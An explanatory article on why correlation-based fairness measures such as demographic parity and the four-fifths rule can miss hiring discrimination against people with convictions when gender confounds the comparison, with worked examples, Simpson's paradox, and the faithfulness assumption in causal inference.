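# How fairness measures based on correlation can miss discrimination when the sensitive attribute is confounded

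## Two ways to ask whether a hiring rule discriminates

Fairness measures are statistical tests of whether a decision rule, such as an employer's way of choosing among applicants, disadvantages people because of a characteristic that should not count against them. This characteristic, called the sensitive attribute, is often race or gender, and in some places it can be a prior criminal conviction. The usual test compares groups, so a hiring rule passes if the employer hires people with convictions about as often as people without them.

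A rule can pass that test and still penalise convictions heavily. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, constructed a hypothetical pool of applicants in which an employer hires the two groups at nearly the same rate, roughly 6% and 5%. In a randomised trial on the same pool, with a coin toss deciding who has a conviction, an employer following the same rule would hire people without convictions more than three times as often as people with them. The penalty doesn't show in the original hiring rates because men in the example have far more convictions than women, so the group with convictions consists almost entirely of men, whom the employer prefers.

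Both results are correct. The nearly equal rates compare applicants with and without convictions, who also differ in other ways. The trial isolates the effect of a conviction on an applicant's chances.

### Convictions as a sensitive attribute

Whether a conviction should count as a sensitive attribute is a legal and moral choice, and US states have made it differently. The Illinois General Assembly's *Conviction record*, a section of the state's Human Rights Act in force since March 2021, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use a conviction record to refuse to hire someone. The two main exceptions are when the record has a substantial relationship to the job and when hiring the person would create an unreasonable risk to property or safety. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Conviction Record Protections* adds that no employer may have a policy barring everyone with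 a record. Because of the exceptions, showing that convictions lower people's chances of being hired does not by itself prove a violation. For example, an employer might lawfully count a theft conviction against someone applying to handle cash but not against someone applying to lay bricks.

Few states go as far as Illinois. *Fair Chance Employment & Occupational Licensing*, a 2022 survey by the Collateral Consequences Resource Center, found general prohibitions in only a handful, including New York, Wisconsin, Hawaii and California. Laws that merely postpone the question about criminal records were much more common. By the start of 2022, 37 states had them for public jobs, and in 15 states they also covered private employers. Washington State has since tightened its law. According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *What Is the Washington Fair Chance Act?*, an employer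 there needs a legitimate business reason to reject an applicant solely for an adult conviction. The latest amendments have applied to employers with 15 or more workers since July 2026.

Federal law does not specifically protect people with convictions, so an applicant has to show that an employer's use of criminal records disproportionately harms a group that civil rights law protects, such as a racial group. On 28 October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces those laws, voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on the subject.

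In the hiring example, the conviction is the sensitive attribute, and gender is the confounder because it affects both convictions and hiring decisions. The employer's preference for men may well be a separate form of discrimination, but it matters here because it hides the penalty on convictions.

### Observing and intervening

We can state the problem with three variables. C is 1 if the applicant has a conviction and 0 if not. G is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. H is 1 if the employer hires the applicant and 0 if not.

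The conditional probability P(H=1 | C=1) is the employer's hiring rate among applicants who have a conviction. To compute it, an analyst sets aside everyone without a conviction and finds the fraction of the remaining applicants who were hired. Comparing this rate with P(H=1 | C=0) means comparing two different groups of people, who may differ in many ways besides their criminal records.

An intervention keeps all the applicants and changes their attribute. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(C=1) for setting C to 1 regardless of the value it would otherwise have had. P(H=1 | do(C=1)) is therefore the hiring rate if every applicant, man or woman, had a conviction, and P(H=1 | do(C=0)) is the rate if none of them had. Statisticians often express the same idea with two potential outcomes for each applicant. H(C=1) is the decision the employer would make if the applicant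 had a conviction, and H(C=0) is the decision if the applicant had none.

Suppose a small employer has eight applicants, four men and four women. Three of the men and one of the women have a conviction. The employer hires the four men without looking at criminal records.

| Applicants | Number | Actual hires | Hires under do(C=1) | Hires under do(C=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a conviction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
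| Men without | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Women with a conviction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women without | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The employer hires three of the four applicants with a conviction and one of the four without, so P(H=1 | C=1) is 3/4 and P(H=1 | C=0) is 1/4. The last two columns show that the employer would hire the four men whether all eight applicants had a conviction or none did. Both interventional rates are therefore 1/2, and the total effect of a conviction, which is the difference between them, is zero. The whole observed gap of 50 percentage points is spurious, meaning that it comes from a common cause and not from any effect of the attribute. Someone who knew only the observed rates might wrongly conclude that a conviction helps people find work.

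Nobody could fill in the last two columns by observation alone, because for each applicant we see only the potential outcome that matches their actual record. A randomised trial avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides who has a conviction, gender no longer has any influence on it. With only eight applicants, chance might still put more men in one arm of the trial, but with thousands the two arms would contain nearly equal shares of men, and this employer would hire about half of each arm. Nobody can assign real convictions this way, but Nabi and Shpitser use the trial as a thought experiment to define a fair rule in their example as one that gives both arms the same probability of a job.

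Recorded data can sometimes stand in for the trial. Suppose that men with convictions and men without them would have fared alike had their records been the same, and that this holds among women as well. Under this assumption, which statisticians call conditional ignorability, the hiring rate of men who have convictions is a fair guide to what all men would face if they had convictions. Averaging over men and women then gives the adjustment formula:

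P(H=1 | do(C=c)) = Σ_g P(H=1 | G=g, C=c) P(G=g)

The sum runs over the values of G. For the small employer it comes to 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2, whichever value c takes. The ordinary conditional probability is an average of the same gender-specific rates, but with different weights:

P(H=1 | C=c) = Σ_g P(H=1 | G=g, C=c) P(G=g | C=c)

Men make up half of all applicants but three quarters of those with a conviction, so they get three quarters of the weight in that group's observed rate. If gender accounts for all the confounding, the rate under intervention differs only in giving men half the weight, which is their share of all applicants. An effect is identified when an analyst can compute it from the recorded data under stated causal assumptions, as the adjustment formula allows here.

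In the small employer's records, the sensitive attribute is associated with hiring but has no effect on it. In Nabi and Shpitser's example, gender does affect hiring, but men and women are hired at almost the same rate because the penalty for convictions offsets most of the advantage of being a man.

### Confounders, mediators and causal graphs

A causal graph is a drawing of such assumptions. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first may directly influence the second. The hiring example has three arrows:

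G → C, G → H, C → H

Gender (G) influences both who has a conviction (C) and whom the employer hires (H), and a conviction also influences hiring. C and H can therefore be associated through two routes in the graph. The arrow C → H is the effect of the conviction. The other route runs backwards from C to G and then forwards to H, and it produces the spurious part of the difference between the groups. A randomised trial would close this second route by deleting the arrow from G to C.

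Leaving out arrows and variables is also an assumption, and often a stronger one than including them. The graph omits age, schooling and neighbourhood, any of which could plausibly affect both convictions and job prospects. Nabi and Shpitser stipulate that only gender affects both, which they can do because the applicants are hypothetical. They note that with real data, an analyst may be unable to measure some confounders.

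A mediator, by contrast, is a variable that the sensitive attribute affects and that in turn affects the decision. To extend the example, suppose a prison sentence leaves a gap in someone's work history and employers dislike gaps, which makes the gap a mediator. The indirect effect of the conviction is the part that occurs through the gap. The direct effect is the part that doesn't, as when an employer turns the applicant down because of the criminal record itself.

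To separate the two, a causal analyst imagines a mixed case in which the applicant has a conviction but also has the work history they would have had without it. Moving from no conviction to this mixed case gives the direct effect. Then letting the work history change as well gives the indirect effect, and the two add up to the total effect. Nabi and Shpitser illustrate such a mixture with a nicotine patch, which can expose a person to as much nicotine as smoking does, but without the smoke.

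Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator depends on which attribute is sensitive. In the hiring example, we are investigating discrimination against people with convictions, so gender is a confounder. If we were investigating discrimination against women instead, gender would be the sensitive attribute, and conviction would be a mediator in the same graph, on the path G → C → H.

### Measures computed from the recorded data

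Most fairness testing involves no causal graph. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard practice, in which a practitioner picks a measure, computes it as a single number on a test set and compares that number with a fixed threshold. The common measures are associational, meaning an analyst can compute them from the joint distribution of the recorded data alone. Five recur in the literature, and two of these require a further variable, Y, which is 1 if the applicant would do the job well and 0 otherwise.

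- Demographic parity, or statistical parity, holds when the employer hires both groups at the same rate: P(H=1 | C=1) = P(H=1 | C=0).
- The four-fifths rule is a looser version that works with a ratio. If people with convictions have the lower hiring rate, the rule requires P(H=1 | C=1) / P(H=1 | C=0) ≥ 0.8.
- Conditional parity holds when the rates are equal within each category of some other recorded variable, here gender: P(H=1 | C=1, G=g) = P(H=1 | C=0, G=g) for both values of g.
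- Equalised odds holds when the rates are equal among applicants who would do the job well, and equal again among those who would not: P(H=1 | C=1, Y=y) = P(H=1 | C=0, Y=y) for both values of y.
- Predictive parity holds when the people hired from each group turn out equally well: P(Y=1 | H=1, C=1) = P(Y=1 | H=1, C=0).

The four-fifths rule comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), it concerns the selection rates of racial, sex and ethnic groups, so applying it to convictions extends it beyond its stated scope. The rule is a guideline for spotting possible discrimination, not a legal test. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the EEOC was close to withdrawing the guidelines.

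Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. An employer could satisfy demographic parity by hiring qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages matched. It can also rule out a perfectly accurate predictor when the groups differ in the outcome being predicted. Equalised odds avoids both problems but requires data on the outcome, Y. These data are hard to get in hiring, because an employer seldom learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

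Hardt and colleagues call a measure oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the decision, the sensitive attribute and the true outcome. Conditional parity is not oblivious, because it also uses gender, but it is still associational. Hardt and colleagues kept to oblivious measures because outsiders often cannot see how a scoring system works or what data its makers trained it on, and can only correlate its scores with other things. Even with full access, going further would require subjective interpretation or causal assumptions about particular features, which they preferred to avoid.

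The small employer's hiring rates for applicants with and without criminal records differ by a factor of three. The ratio of the lower rate (1/4) to the higher (3/4) is one third, far below four fifths, even though the employer ignores criminal records. Conditional parity holds exactly, because the employer hires every man and no woman, whatever their records. An analyst who prefers the second result is relying on the causal judgement that gender is a common cause of convictions and hiring, which can't be made from the table of applicants alone.

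Comparing hiring rates would be sound if people acquired convictions at random. The observed rates in the two groups would then match the rates in the trial, and demographic parity would be a proper test for a total effect. Nabi and Shpitser's objection applies to sensitive attributes that are not acquired at random and that share causes with the decision, some of which may be unrecorded.

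## The hiring example worked through

Nabi and Shpitser specify their example with seven probabilities. Half the applicants are men, 99% of whom have a conviction, compared with 1% of the women. The employer hires 6% of men with convictions, 20% of men without, 1% of women with convictions and 5% of women without. Nothing else about the applicants affects their criminal records or their chances of being hired.

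No real pool of applicants has conviction rates this extreme. They hide the penalty almost completely, but Nabi and Shpitser point out that group comparisons also go wrong in milder cases.

### Hiring rates with and without a conviction

In a pool of 20,000 applicants, the probabilities correspond to the following numbers of people.

| Applicants | Number | Hiring rate | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|
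| Men with a conviction | 9,900 | 6% | 594 |
| Men without | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Women with a conviction | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Women without | 9,900 | 5% | 495 |
| All | 20,000 | 5.55% | 1,110 |

The employer hires 595 of the 10,000 applicants who have a conviction, all but one of them men. It hires 515 of the 10,000 who have none, nearly all of them women. The hiring rates are therefore 5.95% for applicants with convictions and 5.15% for those without. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule. The remaining difference would suggest, if anything, a disadvantage for applicants without convictions.

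The same result follows from the probabilities, with the rates for men and women weighted by their shares of each group:

P(H=1 | C=1) = 0.06 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0595

P(H=1 | C=0) = 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0515

Men make up 99% of the applicants with convictions and 1% of those without. These figures match the conviction rates of men and women only because the pool has equal numbers of men and women and the two conviction rates add up to 100%.

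Because the weights are so lopsided, the comparison is effectively between men with convictions, who have a 6% chance of a job, and women without, who have a 5% chance. We learn almost nothing from it about the other two kinds of applicant, whom we would need to look at to see the penalty. Men without convictions have a 20% chance, but there are only 100 of them in the pool.

The figures are exact probabilities, so the misleading answer does not come from sampling error, and a larger sample would only make it more precise. With 20,000 applicants, a standard significance test would already reject equal hiring rates at the 5% level, and the analyst might conclude that the employer favours people with convictions.

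Nabi and Shpitser's account of the example contains two small slips that don't affect the results. They describe the data as "consisting mostly of people with prior convictions", but their table implies that exactly half the applicants have a conviction. The table must be right, because the published rates of 0.0595 and 0.0515 can be reproduced only if men are 99% of the applicants with convictions and 1% of those without. Since men are half of all applicants, the two groups must be the same size. Nabi and Shpitser also write A for gender in one place, but use G elsewhere in the example.

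### The random trial

Now suppose a coin toss decides who has a conviction. The groups with and without a conviction then each contain about 10,000 applicants, half men and half women. The employer applies the same four hiring rates as before.

| Applicants | Hires in the conviction arm | Hires in the no-conviction arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 men | 300 (6%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| 5,000 women | 50 (1%) | 250 (5%) |
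| All 10,000 | 350 (3.5%) | 1,250 (12.5%) |

The ratio of the two rates is 0.28, far below four fifths. By Nabi and Shpitser's definition of fairness, this rule is very unfair to people with convictions.

The adjustment formula yields the same rates without a trial. To derive it, we start from the fact that the hiring rate in each arm is an average over men and women:

P(H=1 | do(C=c)) = Σ_g P(H=1 | G=g, do(C=c)) P(G=g | do(C=c))

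Giving people convictions, or taking them away, does not change their gender. The share of men under the intervention is therefore the same as in the original pool, and we can replace P(G=g | do(C=c)) with P(G=g). We can also replace P(H=1 | G=g, do(C=c)) with the observed rate P(H=1 | G=g, C=c), because conditional ignorability holds when gender is the only common cause of convictions and hiring. With these two replacements the expression becomes the adjustment formula, and the numbers are:

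P(H=1 | do(C=1)) = 0.06 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.035

P(H=1 | do(C=0)) = 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.125

The calculation is exact when we know the probabilities, but it would be less reliable with real data. The hiring rate of men without convictions gets half the weight in the last line, and an analyst with 20,000 records would have to estimate that rate from about 100 people. The estimated effect of nine percentage points would have a margin of error of roughly four points. With 2,000 records there would be only about ten such men, and the analyst could not rule out that convictions have no effect.

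The trial also assumes that the employer has enough vacancies. The employer hires 1,110 people from the original pool but 1,600 in the trial, because the coin toss leaves about 5,000 men without convictions instead of 100, and the employer favors such men. An employer with a fixed number of jobs could not keep all four hiring rates unchanged. But if it cut them all by the same proportion, hires would fall by that proportion in both arms and the ratio would still be 0.28.

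### How gender hides the penalty

For each group, we can work out how far the observed hiring rate departs from the rate in the trial. As with the small employer, the two rates differ only in the weight they give to men, so subtracting one from the other leaves a product:

P(H=1 | C=c) − P(H=1 | do(C=c)) = [P(H=1 | G=1, C=c) − P(H=1 | G=0, C=c)] × [P(G=1 | C=c) − P(G=1)]

The first bracket is the advantage that men have over women with the same record. The second is the share of men in the group minus their share of the whole pool. The first would be zero if the employer treated men and women alike, and the second would be zero if men and women had convictions equally often. In either case the observed rate would equal the rate in the trial.

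Here neither bracket is zero. Among applicants with convictions, men have an advantage of 5 percentage points, and their share of the group is 49 points above their share of the pool:

0.05 × 0.49 = +0.0245

Among applicants without convictions, men have an advantage of 15 points, but their share is 49 points below their share of the pool:

0.15 × (−0.49) = −0.0735

Confounding raises the observed rate for people with convictions by 2.45 points, from 3.5% to 5.95%. It lowers the observed rate for people without convictions by 7.35 points, from 12.5% to 5.15%. Together, these changes slightly more than cancel the penalty in the observed rates.

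The discrepancy is three times as large for people without convictions because the employer's preference for men is three times as large among them. Nabi and Shpitser attribute the large discrepancy in this group to the extreme conviction rates, which are part of the explanation. These rates bring the second bracket to 0.49 in size, close to the maximum of 0.5 when there are equal numbers of men and women. But the bracket is the same size for people with and without convictions, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

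### Splitting the observed difference

The observed difference between the groups is 5.95 − 5.15, or +0.8 percentage points in favour of people with convictions. The total effect of a conviction is 3.5 − 12.5, or −9.0 points. The spurious part is what gender adds to one group's rate minus what it adds to the other's, which is 2.45 − (−7.35), or +9.8 points. These figures fit together as follows:

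+0.8 = −9.0 + 9.8

An associational measure such as demographic parity uses only the observed difference. A difference of +0.8 could equally come entirely from confounding or entirely from a causal effect of the sensitive attribute.

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) proves that the observed difference always splits this way, however many confounders there are and whether or not anyone has recorded them. Calculating the two parts is harder because it requires the hiring rates under intervention. The adjustment formula gives these rates here only because gender is the sole confounder and the employer's records include it.

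Readers who compare the two papers should watch the signs. Plečko and Bareinboim define the spurious effect for each group as the rate under intervention minus the observed rate, the reverse of the subtraction above. In their version, the spurious effect is −2.45 points for people with convictions and +7.35 for people without, and the split reads:

+0.8 = −9.0 + (7.35 − (−2.45))

They also show why the observed difference is a poor test for any particular kind of discrimination. In their view, a suitable measure should at least be zero whenever the mechanism it is meant to detect is absent. The observed difference fails this requirement for direct effects, indirect effects and spurious associations because it mixes all three. At the small employer with eight applicants, for example, convictions have no effect, but the observed difference is 50 points. Nabi and Shpitser's example shows the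 opposite error, with a large effect and hardly any observed difference.

#### The penalty for people who have convictions

The total effect of −9.0 points is an average over all applicants, including 9,900 women who have no conviction. The 10,000 applicants with convictions lose more. If they had no convictions, the employer would hire 20% of the 9,900 men among them and 5% of the 100 women, or 1,985 people instead of 595. The penalty therefore reduces the number hired from this group by 1,390.

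| Whose hiring rate | If all had a conviction | If none had one | Effect of a conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 3.5% | 12.5% | −9.0 points |
| Applicants who have a conviction | 5.95% | 19.85% | −13.9 points |
| Applicants who have none | 1.05% | 5.15% | −4.1 points |
| Men | 6% | 20% | −14 points |
| Women | 1% | 5% | −4 points |

Statisticians call the figure of −13.9 points the effect of treatment on the treated, with the conviction playing the part of the treatment. Plečko and Bareinboim use it in a second way of splitting the observed difference:

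+0.8 = −13.9 + 14.7

The last number is the difference that would remain if nobody had a conviction. The employer would then hire 19.85% of the people who now have a conviction and 5.15% of the people who don't, only because the first group is almost all men and the second is almost all women.

Both splits are correct. Nabi and Shpitser's imagined trial measures the average over everyone, but an advocate for people with convictions might reasonably prefer the split that describes the people the rule harms.

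### Simpson's paradox

The penalty for a conviction is visible when men and women are considered separately. Among men, 6% of those with a conviction are hired, compared with 20% of those without one. Among women, the rates are 1% and 5%. The ratios are 0.3 for men and 0.2 for women, and both fail the four-fifths rule. Yet when men and women are combined, people with convictions have a slightly higher hiring rate than people without them.

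The hiring example is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association appears, vanishes or reverses when a population is divided into subgroups. Here it reverses, from positive overall to negative in every subgroup.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) sets out the conditions under which a reversal can occur. One is that the groups' possible overall rates must overlap. A group's overall rate has to lie between the rates of its subgroups, so the hiring rate must be between 1% and 6% for people with convictions and between 5% and 20% for people without. These ranges overlap between 5% and 6%, where both observed rates fall. If the employer hired 7% of the women without convictions instead of 5%, the ranges would not overlap, and no mixture of men and women could give people with convictions the higher overall rate.

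Even with the published rates, people with convictions can have the higher hiring rate only if men make up more than 80% of them and less than one fifteenth of everyone else.

A reversal also requires the variable that divides the population to be associated with both of the others. In the example, men are more likely than women to have a conviction and also more likely to get a job (6.14% against 4.96%), despite the penalty on their records. A coin toss would break the association between gender and convictions, so it would also rule out a reversal.

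Pearl states the causal version of this point as a "sure-thing principle". An action that lowers the probability of an outcome in every subgroup must also lower it in the whole population, provided the action does not change who belongs to which subgroup. A conviction lowers a man's chances by 14 points and a woman's by 4, and it does not change anyone's gender. The total effect must therefore lie between −14 and −4 points, and it is −9 if there are equal numbers of men and women.

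Differences and ratios of hiring rates are both safe to use in such a trial, but odds ratios are not. The odds of getting a job are the number of hires divided by the number of rejections, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the odds ratio for a whole population can lie outside the range of the odds ratios for its subgroups, even when random assignment has made the groups comparable. In one example by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, the odds ratio is the same in every subgroup but half as large in the pooled data. An auditor who reports odds ratios might therefore mistake this property of the measure for confounding.

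#### Effects that cancel without any reversal

A total effect can also hide discrimination, but in a different way, because it is an average. Plečko and Bareinboim describe an imaginary startup that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. Half the applicants are young and half are older, so the average effect of gender is zero. Even a perfect randomized trial would find no difference unless the analyst also looked at age.

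Gender has opposite effects in the two age groups, so this is not Simpson's paradox. In the conviction example, everyone suffers the penalty, and the total effect has the right sign for both men and women, although it understates the penalty for men and overstates it for women.

#### History of the paradox

The statisticians Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule wrote about these patterns in 1899 and 1903, long before the patterns had a name. According to the wiki page *Simpson paradox*, Pearson found that the correlation between the length and breadth of human skulls was close to zero within each sex (0.087 among men and −0.042 among women) but 0.197 when he combined the sexes.

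Statisticians now use the term "Yule's association paradox" for cases like this, where an association exists in the whole population but in none of its subgroups. The small employer with eight applicants is another example.

In 1934 the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel gave logic students a full reversal as an exercise. The paradox is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote a paper on it in 1951. The paper's best-known example is closer to the hiring example than Pearson's skulls are. It has 52 patients, of whom 40 received a treatment and 12 did not.

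| Patients | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The treatment seems useless overall, although treated patients did better than untreated patients among both men and women. Men were more likely to recover whether or not they had the treatment, but they made up only a third of the treated patients and more than half of the untreated. If gender is the only confounder, the adjustment formula gives recovery rates of 51.0% with the treatment and 46.6% without. The total effect is then +4.4 points, and a spurious part of −4.4 points cancels it exactly.

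The paradox interested philosophers because it threatened a popular account of causation, in which a cause makes its effect more likely. In 1979 Nancy Cartwright imagined a population in which smokers tend to exercise, and exercise helps the heart more than smoking harms it. In that population, smokers might have less heart disease than non-smokers, even though smoking raises the risk both for people who exercise and for people who don't. Exercise plays the same role here as gender does in the hiring example.

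The most famous case involving discrimination is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Two years later, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell showed that women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. After accounting for department, they found a small bias in favour of women, as *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts.

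The statistical pattern at Berkeley is much like the one in Nabi and Shpitser's hiring example, but the causal graph is different. At Berkeley, gender can influence an applicant's choice of department, so department is a mediator, and dividing the applicants by department removes part of the effect of gender. In the hiring example, gender comes before the conviction, so dividing the applicants by gender removes none of the conviction's effect.

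In a more recent example from medicine, a larger share of people with confirmed Covid-19 died in Italy than in China early in the pandemic, yet within every age group the share was larger in China. Comparing overall death rates and comparing rates by age therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which country's patients fared worse.

#### Why the reversal is surprising

The arithmetic is consistent, so philosophers have asked why so many people find it hard to believe. Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argued in 2011 that the mistake is about proportions, not causes. Suppose that in each of two bags, the big marbles are more often red than the small ones. People would be surprised if the small marbles were more often red once both bags were poured into one box, even though the example doesn't involve causes. In the researchers' survey of university students, only 12% recognised that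 an inequality of this kind in both subgroups does not determine the inequality in the combined group.

Pearl's explanation is that people read ordinary percentages as if they described interventions. Someone who learns that a conviction lowers both men's and women's chances of being hired will expect it to lower applicants' chances overall. This is true in the random trial, where the hiring rates are 3.5% and 12.5%. On Pearl's account, the mistake is to expect the same of the observed rates, which compare a group of men with a group of women.

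The two explanations are hard to separate by experiment, because the causal and statistical conditions that rule out a reversal usually occur together. The marble example suggests that causal thinking can't be the whole explanation. But Pearl's account fits the mistake an auditor would make with this employer's records, which is to take nearly equal hiring rates as evidence that convictions hardly matter.

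## How often confounding hides an effect

One could object that the hiring example is contrived, because Nabi and Shpitser picked conviction rates of 99% and 1%, and the penalty might be easy to see at other rates. They don't work through a milder case. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how closely the confounding has to cancel the penalty to hide it, and on whether anything tends to make the two cancel in practice.

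### Less extreme conviction rates

The four hiring rates in the example are enough to work out what would happen with other conviction rates. The results below are new arithmetic and do not come from Nabi and Shpitser. Suppose a share q of men and a share 1 − q of women have a conviction. With equal numbers of men and women, half of all applicants then have one, whatever the value of q. Men make up a share q of the applicants with convictions and 1 − q of those without, so the hiring rates are:

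P(H=1 | C=1) = 0.06q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.05q

P(H=1 | C=0) = 0.20(1 − q) + 0.05q = 0.20 − 0.15q

| Men with a conviction | Women with a conviction | Hiring rate with a conviction | Hiring rate without | Ratio of lower to higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.5% | 12.5% | 0.28 |
| 60% | 40% | 4.0% | 11.0% | 0.36 |
| 70% | 30% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| 80% | 20% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 0.63 |
| 90% | 10% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 0.85 |
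| 95% | 5% | 5.75% | 5.75% | 1.00 |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 5.15% | 0.87 |

A randomised trial would give 3.5% and 12.5% in every row, because those rates depend only on the hiring rule and the equal numbers of men and women. The observed rates match the trial's rates at q = 0.5, where gender and convictions are unrelated, and they are equal to each other at q = 0.95. The employer passes the four-fifths rule only when q is about 0.88 or higher. If q were below 0.5, women would have more convictions than men, and comparing the observed rates would exaggerate the penalty.

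The objection is partly right, because the four-fifths rule misses this penalty only if nearly nine in ten men but about one in ten women have a conviction.

A pool in which 40% of men and 10% of women have convictions is less unusual. Men then make up 80% of the applicants with convictions and 40% of those without, and the hiring rates for the two groups are 5% and 11%. An auditor would notice that gap but would underestimate the penalty for a conviction, because the observed ratio of hiring rates is 0.45 and the ratio in a trial would still be 0.28.

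With these conviction rates, no preference for men could hide so large a penalty. If the employer hired no women and treated men as before, it would hire 4.8% of applicants with convictions and 8% of those without, a ratio of 0.60. A preference for men can at most double the ratio, because men's share of the applicants with convictions is twice their share of the others, compared with 99 times in the original example.

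A smaller penalty is easier to hide. Suppose the employer hires 19% of men and 4% of women without a conviction, and half those percentages of men and women with one. In the same pool, the observed hiring rates are 8% for people with a conviction and 10% for people without one. The employer just passes the four-fifths rule, although a conviction halves everyone's chances. This requires a preference for men of almost five to one, similar to the original example, where it is four to one among people without convictions and six to one among people with them.

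### The case for ignoring exact cancellation

Researchers who infer causes from data often rule out such cases by assuming faithfulness, meaning that causally connected variables are also statistically associated. Under this assumption, equal hiring rates would be evidence that convictions have no effect on hiring.

The best-known challenge to the assumption is a medical case that the philosopher Germund Hesslow described in the 1970s, which is the standard example in Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects*. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis by producing a chemical in the blood, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which carries its own risk of thrombosis. If the two effects were equally strong, women on the pill would get thrombosis as often as other women.

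Both routes in Hesslow's case are effects of the pill, so even a randomised trial would find no overall difference. In the hiring example, a spurious association cancels out a real effect, which a trial would reveal. But someone who has only the recorded rates faces the same problem in both cases, because the two variables are causally connected yet show no association.

Defenders of faithfulness reply that such a balance would be an extraordinary coincidence. Applied to the hiring example, their argument runs as follows.

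1. If convictions affect hiring, the two groups can have equal hiring rates only when the spurious part is exactly as large as the effect and has the opposite sign.
2. An exact match requires finely tuned parameters. With the hiring rates in the table, it happens at q = 0.95 and at no other value.
3. Finely tuned values take up no room among all the possible values, just as a point has no length and a surface has no volume. Mathematicians say that such a set has measure zero.
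4. If the parameters come from a smooth probability distribution, they have no chance of landing in a set of measure zero.
5. Equal hiring rates therefore indicate that convictions have no effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved the claim about measure for linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. In a linear version of Hesslow's case, let α be the effect of the pill on pregnancy, β the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis, and γ the effect of the pill on thrombosis through the blood. The pill and thrombosis are uncorrelated only if αβ = −γ, which defines a surface in the three-dimensional space of possible values of α, β and γ.

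Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, compares the argument to throwing an infinitely thin dart at a board and asking how likely it is to hit a particular line. The line has no area, but the probability also depends on how the player throws. The philosopher Daniel Steel showed that the probability is zero if each parameter varies continuously, even once we know the values of the others. Only a player who could aim at the line with perfect precision would break this condition.

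Because exact cancellation is possible, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats faithfulness as a rule of method rather than a law about causes. Under this rule, if two causal graphs fit the data, we should prefer the one that implies the observed independence over the one that merely allows it.

This rule would lead to the wrong graph for the employer's records at q = 0.95. Convictions and hiring are independent in the whole pool but associated among men and among women. The graph C → G ← H implies this pattern, with having a conviction and getting the job both influencing an applicant's gender. We can reject that graph because gender comes first. Anyone who knows the order of the variables and has recorded all of them can test each arrow directly, without assuming faithfulness. But an auditor without data on gender has only the equal hiring rates, and must assume faithfulness to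 conclude anything from them about the effect of convictions.

### Near-cancellation

Exact cancellation may have probability zero, but an auditor can also miss discrimination when q is near the value that makes the hiring rates equal. Suppose there are 20,000 applicants, half of them with convictions. A difference in hiring rates then has to exceed about 0.65 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, and the true difference is smaller than that for any q between about 0.92 and 0.98. With 2,000 applicants, the threshold is higher, and the true difference falls below it for any q above about 0.84.

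Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) studied what share of the possible parameter values in linear models produces near-cancellation, in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*. They counted a model as failing if any two variables that should be associated had a correlation weaker than a chosen threshold, either overall or after holding some other variables fixed. A correlation has to be roughly 1/√n to stand out in a sample of n records, so a threshold of 0.1 corresponds to about a hundred records, 0.01 to ten thousand and 0.001 to a million.

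One simulation study generated thousands of random graphs and drew the strength of each arrow uniformly between −1 and 1. With ten variables, each linked to two others on average, nearly all the models failed at a threshold of 0.1. About 90% failed at 0.01, and about 70% failed at 0.001.

How often confounding hides an effect depends heavily on the shape of the graph. In a tree, only one route connects any two variables, so routes cannot cancel, and a correlation is small only if some arrow on the route is weak. In a graph with loops, two strong routes can offset each other. For ten variables and a threshold of 0.01, Uhler and colleagues' formulas imply that at least 9% of models fail on a tree, at least 37% on a single ring, and more than 99.9% on one graph with many overlapping loops. Excluding weak arrows greatly reduced the failures on trees but made hardly any difference on the graph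 with many loops. The hiring example is a small loop, because an arrow connects each pair of its three variables.

These figures overstate the danger to an auditor, however, because one near-zero correlation anywhere in the model is enough to count as a failure. With ten variables there are more than 11,000 correlations to check, and an auditor who compares hiring rates is looking at one. For the three variables in the hiring example, let a be the strength of the arrow from gender to convictions, b from gender to hiring, and c from convictions to hiring. In the linear model of Uhler and colleagues, the covariance of convictions and hiring is:

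cov(C, H) = c(1 + a²) + ab

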